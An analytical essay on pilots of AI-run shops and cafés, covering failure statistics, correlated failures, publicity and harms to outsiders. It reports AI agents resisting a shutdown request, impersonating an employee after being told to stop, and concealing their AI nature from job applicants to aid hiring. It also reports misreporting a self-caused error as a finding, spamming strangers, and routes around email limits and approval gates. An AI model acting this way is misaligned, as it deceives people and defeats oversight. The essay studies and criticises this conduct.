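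Common events are much easier to study. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to test for road injuries, which Americans reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles. Likewise, a month in a shop can show a lot about late orders and wrong prices, which may happen every week, but almost nothing about a major fraud or a customer's severe allergic reaction.

Kalra and Paddock also had a human record to compare the cars with, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and the government counts traffic deaths. Similar statistics don't seem to exist for how often human shopkeepers lose $10,000 to a forged document. Without them, an owner could put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate but couldn't tell whether a human would do better.

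The test cars nearly always had trained drivers ready to take over. After a takeover, developers could work out whether the car would have crashed without the driver. Pilots of AI operators need the same analysis when a person must approve some of the agent's actions, and a bad purchase that the person stopped should count as a failure of the agent. Otherwise, days without incidents show how well the agent and its supervisor work together, not how the agent would perform if the owner later removed the supervisor.

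### Why thirty days in a shop count for less

The rule of three assumes that each day is a fresh, independent test. In one shop, the same agent deals with the same staff, suppliers and regular customers every day, so a second quiet week may add little to the first. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of days by

1 + (n − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between days. If r is 0.2, then 30 days are worth only about 4.4 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 10 percent to almost 50 percent a day. Nobody has measured r for an AI-run shop, but it is unlikely to be zero. Pan and colleagues list dependence between failures as a common problem in field records of AI systems. After Luna lost track of its handbook, for example, it met one late arrival after another with the same pleasant reply, so the 17 late shifts were closer to one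 failure repeated than to 17 separate ones.

Problems can also take longer to appear than the pilot lasts. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 102 days before it stopped, so a 30-day trial might have ended with a healthy balance and no sign of trouble. The owner may not notice surplus stock or false notes building up until the shop runs out of cash or the agent acts on a meeting that never happened.

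Rare losses make a pilot's results especially misleading. Suppose an agent earns $50 a day but has one chance in 1,000 each day of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $100 a day, so the business loses $50 a day on average. Yet 97 percent of 30-day pilots would end without the big loss and with a profit of $1,500. A year-long pilot would still miss it about 70 percent of the time. Claudius's bad day with the tungsten cubes was cheap only because the office shop was so small. An agent with a larger budget could lose much more by making the same mistake.

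The agent may also change during the trial. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, its tools or its sources of information change, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. Suppose the organisers replace the model after 60 of a shop's 100 quiet days. If they can't show that the two models behave alike, only the last 40 days count for the new one, and the limit is about 7 percent a day, more than twice the limit for 100 days.

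Organisers often change the scaffold because something has gone wrong, so the earlier failures came from a system no longer in use, and the new system has hardly run. Project Vend had this problem throughout its second phase.

The customers change as well. The novelty wears off for curious visitors, and other people come to trick the agent. In the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, Claudius kept to its rules with a handful of users but collapsed after nearly 70 journalists joined. So the agent's failure rate depends on who is talking to it. Thirty quiet days with honest customers don't show the limit of what a fraudster could do, because a fraudster doesn't turn up at random and can keep trying until something works.

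Kapoor and colleagues note that the information available to an agent online grows over time, so repeating a test a year later does not reproduce the original conditions. An agent that can search the web might now find articles about the tungsten cubes before anyone asks it for one.

### A thousand copies of one manager

If a chain of 1,000 shops used the same model and scaffold in every shop, a forged letter that fooled the AI in one shop could fool it in all of them, whereas a letter that fooled one human manager might not fool the next.

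Suppose a company runs 1,000 shops, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day, and each failure costs $500. If the failures are independent, about one shop fails on an average day, and six or more fail on the same day only once in four or five years. The company can treat the $500 a day as a running cost. If the shops instead all fail together for the same reason, the company sees no failures on most days, but about once in 1,000 days every shop fails and it loses $500,000. The average cost is $500 a day in both cases.

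A pilot in one shop can't distinguish these two situations, because the shop has the same one in 1,000 chance of failing each day in both. Its organisers could run it for ten years and still not know whether other copies would have failed on the same days.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave a misleading result. Seymour Cash and Claudius had this problem within one small business, and Andon Labs' replays of the search for Luna's new employee suggest it could also occur across shops. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the same applicant despite the same warning signs. If that applicant had applied to 21 shops with AI managers, every shop might have made an offer. The replays covered several models, so using different models in different shops might not have helped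 much.

Real copies wouldn't all fail at exactly the same time. Each shop would have its own records, suppliers and conversations, so a mistake that depends on a crowded context window might appear in one shop weeks before another. But some causes, such as a model update or an outage at the company that runs the model, would affect every shop at once. Anyone who found a trick that worked in one shop would also have a reason to try it in the other 999.

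Using copies does let a company that finds a fault in one shop repair the shared scaffold everywhere the same day, while it would have to retrain 1,000 human managers one by one. This only helps if the company notices the first failure before the others happen.

A larger business may also produce failures that a small one can't. Pan and colleagues describe experiments with hierarchies of agents in which agents exceeded their authority more often as tasks passed through more layers of delegation, even when they completed more of the work. An office shop with two or three agents has very few layers, so a company could learn little from its good behaviour about a chain with regional and national AI managers.

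### Old failures may say little about new models

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first office shop in the spring of 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Its failures may therefore make current models look worse at running a shop than they are.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly results on practical work go out of date. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, roughly double the 8.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had a better scaffold, so the improvement didn't come from the models alone.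 An owner who uses a new model with a new scaffold would benefit from both, but Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests whether models could do its own employees' jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. One Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task. But Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of the two models' work.

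In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI manager could make the same kind of error by forgetting to switch on an advertising campaign and concluding that nobody wants the product.

Epoch then tried newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models and four others did not meet the employee standard, although the two lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. This is good evidence that some of the gap remains in the latest models, but it comes from a research office, and running a café requires different skills.

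The Epoch scores may also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score low. Coverage of live pilots may have a similar bias, since an office shop that has become "a bit boring" attracts fewer articles than one that sells tungsten cubes at a loss.

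Newer models may also fail in different ways. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. This is the impression of one user with early access to the model. If it is right, an invented payment account like Claudius's should now be rare, and organisers should look for subtler faults, such as poor judgement about what customers want.

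Rerunning an old pilot with a new model and changing nothing else would help, but nobody appears to have published such a trial. Project Vend and the newsroom trial both changed other things along with the model. Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published separate results for Andon Market since its switch to Fable 5.2. The company's replays of Luna's dismissal case kept the facts fixed, but they cover only one decision in one shop.

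Claude Opus 4.8's poor results on Vending-Bench 2 showed that a newer model isn't always a better manager. Mistakes caused by a lack of skill will probably become less common as models improve. An owner has less reason to expect misconduct to become less common, because a more capable model may also be better at it.

### Designs that would show more

A single shop would need more than eight years to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 days, but Andon Market changed its model within its first eight months. Organisers can't wait that long, so they would have to collect the evidence in many places at once. For example, 100 shops could provide 3,000 days of trading in one month.

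Those 3,000 days would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones, because all the shops might share the same weaknesses. Varying the shops' neighbourhoods, suppliers, customers and opening dates would help. Running shops in parallel would also let organisers measure the problem directly. If they recorded the date and cause of every failure, they could see whether failures were scattered across the month or 40 shops failed on the same afternoon. They would still need to run some shops for much longer than a month to catch problems that build up slowly.

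Online businesses are much cheaper than physical shops. The fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost a total of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Organisers could start with 100 small online shops and use a few physical ones to study staff, deliveries and spoiled food.

Randomly assigning human and AI managers works only with enough shops, and the number needed depends on how much their results vary:

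shops per group ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of monthly profit among similar shops, and d is the difference that organisers want to detect. With the number of shops the formula gives, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference if it exists and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If s is $5,000, detecting a difference of $5,000 takes about 16 shops per group, and detecting $2,000 takes about 100. With ten shops per group, a trial could reliably detect only a difference of about $6,300 or more. Organisers could use fewer shops by matching each AI-run shop with a similar human-run one, or by comparing each shop with its own earlier sales.

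An organiser with one shop could put an AI in charge for some months and a human for others, in random order. This is cheaper, but the results are messier because a human who takes over in June inherits whatever the AI bought in May. It would work best for decisions whose effects end quickly, such as the daily bread order.

Publishing the criteria in advance makes it harder for organisers to present a lucky result as a success. Suppose they track five independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is then 23 percent, and they may be tempted to put that one in the headline. They should also fix the closing date, so they can't stop after a good week, and set a rule for changes to the agent. The simplest rule is to freeze the model and scaffold for the whole trial, except for urgent safety repairs. Any such repair restarts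 the count of quiet days.

Even 100 shops might see very few forged documents in a month, so organisers can stage the attacks themselves. Pan and colleagues include hostile inputs and deliberate errors among the ways to speed up testing of AI systems. A shop that normally receives one forged invoice a month would take five years to see 60, but a team of testers could send 60 in a week. If the agent rejected them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 5 percent per attempt.

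The 60 invoices would have to differ, because sending the same forgery 60 times mostly repeats one test. The testers should also be free to change tactics when an attempt fails, as Katherine Long did at the *Journal*, and they should record how many messages and hours each success took. An attack that takes 140 messages is a smaller threat than one that works on the first try, unless the goods are valuable enough to make the effort worthwhile for a thief.

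Staged attacks could also reveal whether copies fail together. Testers could send the same forged invoice to all 100 shops on the same day and count how many pay it. The company can probably afford the loss if five pay, but if 95 do, one good forgery could take money from almost every shop in the chain.

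## Experiment, demonstration or publicity

Andon Labs opened one boutique and one café, gave each AI manager a name and told the public about them. Nobody has run a trial with 100 shops and staged attacks. One shop gives a poor estimate of a failure rate, though it is a good way to get people talking about AI managers. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Andon Market as having "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". Sociologists have argued for decades about what technology tests are for, and their distinctions help to judge whether Barmann is right.

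### A train crash on television

In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at 100 miles per hour into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The public had been unwilling to take the experts' word that the flasks were safe, so the Board let millions of viewers watch one survive. Straight afterwards, the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people weren't convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*). The Board's public affairs department made a film of the crash, *Operation Smash Hit*.

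Harry Collins argued in 1988 that events like this look like experiments but are demonstrations, which are rehearsed performances meant to convince an audience. The people who run an experiment don't know how it will turn out. The Board had spent four years and about £4 million on testing, so its engineers had good reason to expect the flask to survive. Viewers could see that it did, but they couldn't tell from the pictures whether this was the worst accident a flask might suffer.

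By this standard, the first phase of Project Vend was an experiment. Nobody had planned the tungsten cubes or the blue blazer, and the shop lost money. A caption in Anthropic's first report nevertheless calls the setup a "demonstration", and phase two was closer to being one. Anthropic kept adjusting the shop as it ran, and the results improved. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it mainly shows that a shop can do well after enough adjustments. The outcome of the *Wall Street Journal* trial was more open, because Anthropic had handed the shop to people it didn't control.

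A single event can be both a demonstration and an experiment. Andon Labs' trial with Fortune's staff featured in Lukas Petersson's appearance before executives at the magazine's conference in June 2026, a good setting for a demonstration. But the trial was hardly a rehearsed success. The agent, Vendo, had lost track of orders and had refused a request to shut itself down and give control back to a human. Lichtenberg reports that this refusal gave Petersson pause. It may have been reasonable, since a shop agent shouldn't close whenever a customer tells it to.

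### How much a test resembles real use

Trevor Pinch pointed out in 1993 that engineers can draw conclusions about real use from a test only if they judge the two to be alike in the ways that matter. They can't make that judgment from the test alone, because a test always differs from real use in some respects and somebody has to decide which differences are important.

Like an ordinary shop, Andon Market has rent, suppliers and employees. But its customers have to phone Luna to pay, many of them come to see the AI, and Andon Labs can cover the losses. An admirer and a critic could therefore agree on what happened there and still disagree about what would happen in a chain of AI-run shops.

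The customers in a test also stand in for later customers. *The User Paradox in Technology Testing* (Hetland, 2011) quotes Pinch's remark that some trials are about projecting from the test to the "actual use of the user". Claudius's first customers, who worked for an AI company, were probably harder on it than most office workers would be, though perhaps easier than a real fraudster.

Hetland, who has followed technology trials for nearly thirty years, writes that experimenters tend to blame a failure on the design of the test rather than the technology. Anthropic's first report partly fits this pattern, because it attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to the scaffold. That explanation may well be correct, but phase two couldn't confirm it, because Anthropic changed the model as well as the scaffold. If organisers blame every failure on the setup, no result can count against the model.

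### Testing the people around the shop

Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, argue that many modern tests change the society they take place in, so that social life itself is being tested. They think sociologists should study what a test leads to as well as its official results. One of their examples is American nuclear testing in the 1950s. A group of citizens and scientists in St. Louis responded by asking families to send in children's baby teeth. The teeth of children born in 1954 contained four times as much radioactive strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. The survey became a public test of the government's assurances and helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963.

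The Stockholm café also became a test of labour rules written for human employers, which inspectors had to apply to a workplace where software gives the orders. Sweden's labour protection authorities inspected the café, and Lichtenberg reports that it passed. Petersson presents the result as a success for the AI, but it may reflect the rules as much as the AI's conduct. The agent was messaging baristas at all hours, and either the inspectors didn't consider this or the rules they applied allowed it.

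Axios called Andon Market, in San Francisco, "part store and part social experiment". The store tests whether people will work for an AI and whether customers will put up with phoning one to buy something. Andon Labs has studied these questions less closely than the agent's decisions. It counted leave requests and late arrivals, but most of what the public knows about how the staff felt comes from journalists who asked them.

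Trials of driverless cars have a similar gap. In *Do automated vehicle trials test society?*, Marres (2025) studied British street trials, mainly in the West Midlands, and answered the title's question with "a firm no and yes". The trials do "double duty as tests of society", but have what Marres calls social deficits.

### What the organisers gain

Anthropic's two main reasons for running the office shop are to collect data on how AI will affect the economy, including whether AI managers would replace existing jobs or lead to new kinds of business, and to get early warning of greater autonomy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, it already monitors whether its models could do AI research. Anthropic says in its first report that an AI that could improve itself and earn money unaided would be "a striking new actor in economic and political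 life". Criminals could use a profitable agent to fund themselves, and a more advanced AI might have its own reasons to gather resources. A profitable shop would therefore be a possible warning sign for Anthropic's safety researchers, even though it would help the company's sales.

Andon Labs says it wants to find problems before AI managers become common. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press the café was meant to reveal "what ethical questions arise" when an AI employs people. In its August post about the dismissal, the company called Luna a preview of a relationship between AIs and humans that might become very common. It said it wanted that future to be "a happy one for humans" and that it chose to study dismissal because it is one of the most sensitive parts of the relationship.

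Both companies also get attention and have something to sell. Anthropic sells access to Claude. Andon Labs tests models, supplies AI-run vending machines to other AI companies and has begun offering outsiders its platform for AI-run businesses. At the Fortune conference, Lukas Petersson advised every large company to have an AI run a "shadow copy" of it alongside the real one, to see how close the AI was to replacing it. He estimated, without giving data, that replacement was zero years away for a vending machine company, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. The advice could be useful, since a shadow copy can make mistakes without harming anyone. But an executive who followed it might well need a supplier with experience of AI-run businesses, and Andon Labs is one of the few.

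News outlets benefit too, because an AI boss makes a good story. Barmann admits that SFist was "playing into the hand" of Andon Labs by covering the dismissal.

### Are the pilots stunts?

Others had suspected a stunt before Barmann. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) suggested in April that the company was "perhaps" mostly after media attention, and The Star noted the same month that some people might call the shop a stunt. But nobody outside Andon Labs can check its motives, so critics have a stronger case when they focus on how the company set up the trial.

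Andon Labs gets publicity whether Luna succeeds or fails, so it has little commercial reason to design a trial that could distinguish success from failure. According to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the company presented Andon Market as a "controlled experiment". Such an experiment normally compares two groups that differ in only one respect, but Andon Market has no comparison shop.

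Some of its choices make better publicity than research. For example, making customers phone Luna to pay shows off the AI but may lose the shop sales. The dismissal, which was the shop's biggest news story, was also partly the organisers' doing, as Barmann suspected.

Calling a shop an experiment can also excuse its failures. Marres and Stark observe that people sometimes describe a past action as a test to disown a mistake ("It was just a test"). An ordinary shop that bought 1,000 toilet covers for its staff bathroom would have wasted its money, but Andon Labs can say that it learned something. The excuse is good only if the company records what it learned and uses it.

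Andon Market published a reply in Luna's name 13 days after opening. Luna accepted that some customers came out of curiosity, but wrote that curiosity "won't sustain a three-year lease" and that the shop would fail fast if it wasn't also good at business. This defence is weak because its author is the product whose abilities are in dispute, and because the prediction has not come true. The shop had made no profit after four months but stayed open because Andon Labs was willing to keep it going. An ordinary owner would eventually have run out of money, so the organisers' funding removes the test Luna proposed.

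The founders' early caution is a better reply. When Luna forecast a profit within three months, they told KTVU that this was unlikely. A company staging a success probably wouldn't have said that. Andon Labs has also published many of its agents' failures, and Anthropic let a newspaper expose its model's mistakes. A critic could answer that a spectacle doesn't need to succeed. Failures also harm Andon Labs less than they would most companies, since finding faults in AI is part of its business. Anthropic had more to lose, though it had already released a newer generation of Claude by the time it described Claudius's first month in June 2025.

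The critics are right that Andon Market is badly designed for measuring whether an AI can run a shop well, but people can still learn from it. Luna's handbook dropped out of the AI's working memory, and anyone building an AI manager can use that finding even if Andon Labs wanted publicity. Barmann calls the shop a stunt but similarly concedes that it could be a "harbinger" of how ordinary businesses will work.

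The organisers' motives matter most when outsiders cannot check their claims. Andon Labs decides which incidents to publish, and it may prefer the ones that make good stories. Its detailed account of one employee's lateness deserves more trust than Petersson's claim that humans could hardly run a vending machine better, because he gave no sales figures to support it.

### "Business Boomed" and "Out of Business"

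The two headlines about the Stockholm café, Landymore's on 12 May 2026 and the one from PYMNTS three days later, rested on different figures.

| | Landymore | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|
| Figure behind the headline | More than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent, against $5,700 in sales | About $4,659 in sales |
| Period | From mid-April until the Associated Press report | The first 14 days |
| What it leaves out | How much of the spending was a one-time cost | All costs |

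The figures don't contradict each other, and neither article worked out a profit.

Both headlines described a trend, but each article gave only one sales total. Business can boom only if sales are rising, and a café is inexorably going out of business only if its losses will continue. Comparing the two totals doesn't help much, because neither article gives the date on which Landymore's $5,700 was counted. The café took in about $333 a day in its first two weeks, so the extra $1,000 or so could be three more days at the same pace or a much longer period of slower trade.

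The articles were more balanced than their headlines. PYMNTS described missed supplier deadlines and the eggs that nobody could cook. Landymore found Mona "admirably competent" at setting up the café and thought its performance could be seen as either good or bad. By November the café's sales were so low that Landymore's headline looked closer to the truth, but he couldn't have known that from the figures he had in May.

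Coverage of Project Vend's second phase had a similar problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that new models and tools had made the AI profitable. Anthropic did report that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, but it also joked that a cynic might question expanding a business internationally when it couldn't yet "reliably make a profit on even the most in-demand items".

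### What the jokes do

Comic failures help people understand a real risk. Many readers who would not finish an article about context windows will remember a café with 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. The story is accurate, and it shows them that an AI manager can forget what it has already bought.

The same stories can make the systems seem harmless. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) treats Luna's buying as a mild eccentricity. SFist's April headline put unequal pay for women next to the candles, although unequal pay could be a serious wrong to an employee, unlike excess stock. In contrast, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry about the same shop in a database of AI incidents, lists misinformation, privacy concerns and operational problems. An AI generated that summary, and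 it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but it describes conduct that few people would find funny in a human boss.

The tungsten cubes are funny partly because the loss was small and a wealthy AI company bore it. An agent that accepts whatever it is told could do much more damage if it managed a pharmacy's stock or a pension fund's payments.

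The organisers encourage the comedy too. Anthropic named its chief executive agent Seymour Cash and captioned a photograph of the shop "The future as a mini-fridge". The jokes probably helped its findings reach people who would never read a technical report, but they make it harder to complain that journalists didn't take the shop seriously.

Funny stories about a pilot can also keep circulating after its model has been replaced. In May 2026, five months after Anthropic reported that the office shop had improved, Landymore recalled the original trial as "even more disastrous" than the café and didn't mention the improvement. Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* introduces the San Francisco boutique as a new attempt after the failure of the "socialist" vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. That machine failed while journalists were deliberately trying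 to break it. A reader could easily conclude that Luna was the same AI and that it had gone bankrupt under normal conditions.

Nobody appears to have measured how these stories affect public opinion, and people who see the failures up close may still think AI threatens some jobs. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista who displays Mona's worst purchases on a "wall of shame", told the Associated Press that workers like him were "pretty much safe". He thought middle managers were the ones who should worry about their jobs.

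### When an AI shopkeeper becomes normal

Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, and by then an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". The company considered this normality worth studying in its own right. Marres and Stark would look for this kind of effect, which wouldn't appear in the shop's accounts.

Some of this inattention may have been justified, since Claudius was making fewer bad deals. But people can get used to a system that hasn't become any safer. When customers stop testing an agent, incidents fall even if the agent is just as easy to fool. Anthropic brought in the *Journal*'s reporters for this reason. An ordinary business would be less likely to invite outsiders to attack its AI manager once its staff had stopped paying attention.

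Anthropic's employees work with AI every day, so they may have got used to Claudius faster than other people would. Luna's customers and Mona's baristas are closer to the general public. Andon Labs could ask them the same questions every few months, such as whether they would trust the agent with their pay or personal data, and compare the answers with the number of mistakes the agent was making. If trust rose while the mistakes continued, people would be getting used to the agent faster than it was improving.

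## Costs to people outside the pilot, and who answers for them

The Stockholm police did not choose to deal with an AI operator, whereas Luna's customers chose to walk into the shop and Mona's baristas applied for their jobs. Mona applied for the café's outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that Swedes use to prove who they are. The application included a sketch that Mona had generated without seeing the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

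This probably took an officer a few minutes, and people submit bad drawings too. But a person who has spent an hour on a seating plan has a reason to get it right the first time. An agent can produce one in seconds, so it loses almost nothing if the police reject it, while the police still have to read every plan it submits.

Mona's suppliers had more ways to protect themselves. After making a mistake in an order, Mona often sent several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. A wholesaler can charge for late changes or drop a troublesome customer, though a small bakery that needs the business may put up with it.

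Officials also had to deal with emails that Mona wrote in employees' names. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona was trying to get an alcohol licence and impersonated an employee again after being told to stop. The second impersonation is harder to excuse, because by then the organisers knew what Mona might do and that telling it to stop might not be enough.

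Other agents have imposed on strangers, such as the people Bottleneck Labs' agents spammed and billed. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model acted against a real software project that had no part in the test.

### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer, work towards goals that the organisers change every few weeks. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents and the goal of raising money for charity. By 2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026).

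In late 2025 the agents began writing to people outside the experiment. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so relatively few emails could have reached anyone.

On Christmas Day the organisers told the agents to "do random acts of kindness", and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the public logs. The agent wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14 and Guido van Rossum at 10:28, both of whom had created well-known programming languages. At 10:43 it sent six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, whose email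 address it had found in the records of a code change.

Pike replied publicly, with a lot of swearing, that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, which mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov.

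The email to Pike stated clearly that it came from an AI system and warned that AI Village would publish any conversation by default, but Pike had not asked to receive it. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, although the company had nothing to do with the experiment.

Pike had once helped play a similar trick on strangers. *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* describes how he designed a program that posted computer-generated messages to an online discussion group, where many readers took it for a person. Those readers got no warning, but they could skip a post in a public forum, whereas the Christmas emails went to individual people.

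Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He said the organisers should probably have done this earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations as part of a goal to reduce poverty. Willison thinks AI Digest missed the point in its earlier article by treating the errors in the 300 emails as the interesting problem. He thinks the problem was that nobody reviewed the emails before the agents sent them to real people.

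Binksmith also thought that the emails had wasted very little time, and the arithmetic supports him. If all 300 of the earlier emails had reached somebody and each had taken 30 seconds to read and delete, they would have taken two and a half hours in total, or $150 worth of time at $60 an hour. An experiment could afford that, but the organisers didn't ask the recipients or offer them anything.

### Should a person approve what the agent sends?

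In May 2026, Willison made the same objection to the Stockholm café. He considers the sketch and the "EMERGENCY" emails worse than the note to Pike, because they made people do extra work. He doesn't think it is ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and he wants organisers to keep a human in charge of any outbound action that affects others.

If Mona sends 40 messages a day to people outside the café and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends a minute on each, the reviewing would cost $40 a day, about half of what the café might take in on a day with ten purchases. The organisers could save most of this by checking only applications to officials and first messages to strangers. Mona could order bread without review, since bakers can charge for the trouble it causes them, while a police officer or a stranger can't.

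Approval gates also have to be hard to get around. Willison realised that if AI Village had disabled its agents' email accounts, they could have used a browser to register new ones. When Bottleneck Labs' agents reached their email limits, they sent invoices instead. A gate therefore needs to cover every tool agents can use to reach another person, including the browser and the payment system.

Andon Labs is sceptical of this kind of safeguard. The company writes in *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". A reasonable argument for this view is that people who approve hundreds of harmless messages stop reading them carefully, and businesses will want to save the cost of a reviewer. If companies are going to run agents without one, a pilot that keeps a reviewer tests the wrong system. On this view, it's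 better for a baker to get a few confusing emails now, while researchers are watching, than for thousands to get them later from companies that aren't watching.

But the organisers could often learn the same thing without involving outsiders. Anyone at Andon Labs who looked at Mona's sketch before it went to the police would have learned that Mona draws streets it has never seen. Organisers do need real recipients to find out what happens next, such as whether an agent backs off when a supplier complains. For that, they could pay a few suppliers who know about the experiment to take part. These suppliers might be more patient than others, which would make the results less realistic, but they would have agreed to be involved.

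The lessons also have to reach the companies that use agents later. By September 2026, nine months after the emails to Pike, agents on a platform called iLands were flooding inboxes with offers of paid work (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). The agents use their earnings to pay for their own computing. One offered to check an article's facts for $20, and another asked for a fee to explain what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who writes about AI consciousness, received about 40 of these emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some way.

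Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and acknowledged the burden on recipients. iLands then added a way to unsubscribe, and Tang said it was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write and whether several could contact the same person. Although the Christmas emails had been widely discussed, iLands had not put these controls in place before its agents started writing to strangers.

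The case also shows how small harms add up. Forty emails at 30 seconds each would take Sebo 20 minutes, but the owner of any one agent might see only a single polite message. *When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo, 2026) describes an iLands email that disclosed it was from an AI, offered a specific criticism of a product and ended with "no is a complete answer". One such email is hardly a nuisance, but agents tend to pick the same people because they look for well-known people with relevant work and public email addresses. No single agent or owner can see the total, so only the platform can limit it.

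iLands was a commercial service, not a supervised pilot, so it doesn't show that pilots themselves cause large harms. Some organisers have also learned from these incidents. Binksmith reported that the AI Village agents were following the new instruction, and Andon Labs banned cold outreach in Make Me a Million-Bench. The defence of small harms is convincing when the organisers change something afterwards and could not have learned the same lesson from willing participants. The sketch fails the second condition.

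Organisers sometimes add that public experiments help people understand what AI can do. A critic commenting on *My pitch for the AI Village*, which argues for funding the project, replied that people already see ChatGPT getting better. Even if the critic is wrong, AI Village could show people what its agents can do by publishing their drafts without sending them.

### What Luna told job applicants

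Job applicants deal with an AI operator voluntarily, but they can't agree to be interviewed by an AI if they don't know the interviewer is an AI. Luna sometimes told them only if they asked directly. The Next Web quotes Luna's explanation that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* also says Luna chose not to disclose this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring.

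Few job advertisements begin by describing the manager, so Luna has a point about the listing. But its reason, that this might deter applicants, is also the best argument for telling them before the interview. If the information would have deterred some of them, it mattered to their decision, and Luna left it out to get a different one. An applicant who found out after the short interview had lost little time, but someone who left another job before learning that the manager was an AI would have lost much more.

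Andon Labs could have prevented this by adding a fixed sentence to every advertisement and to the start of every call. An agent trying to fill a vacancy shouldn't decide whether applicants hear something that might put them off.

Mona mistakenly invited applicants to in-person interviews, which it couldn't conduct. An applicant who believed the invitation could have wasted an afternoon. Most applicants aren't hired, so they don't receive the pay that Andon Labs guarantees to the people its agents hire.

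### Employees in an experiment

As the legal employer, Andon Labs protects the staff's pay, but the agent can still be an inconsiderate manager. According to Nova News, Stockholm barista Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP that his salary was good but that Mona messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for the café's purchases himself. Even if the café pays him back, he is lending his employer money without interest.

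Hanna Petersson told AFP that examining such issues was part of the experiment, and that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had not offered a good salary. The company was therefore willing to correct Mona over pay, but apparently let the night-time messages continue. Organisers have an incentive not to intervene, because a manager's bad behaviour is useful data and correcting it ends the observation. A few nights would have been enough to establish that Mona ignores the time of day. After that, Grzelczak was being disturbed, and perhaps losing sleep, for very little new information.

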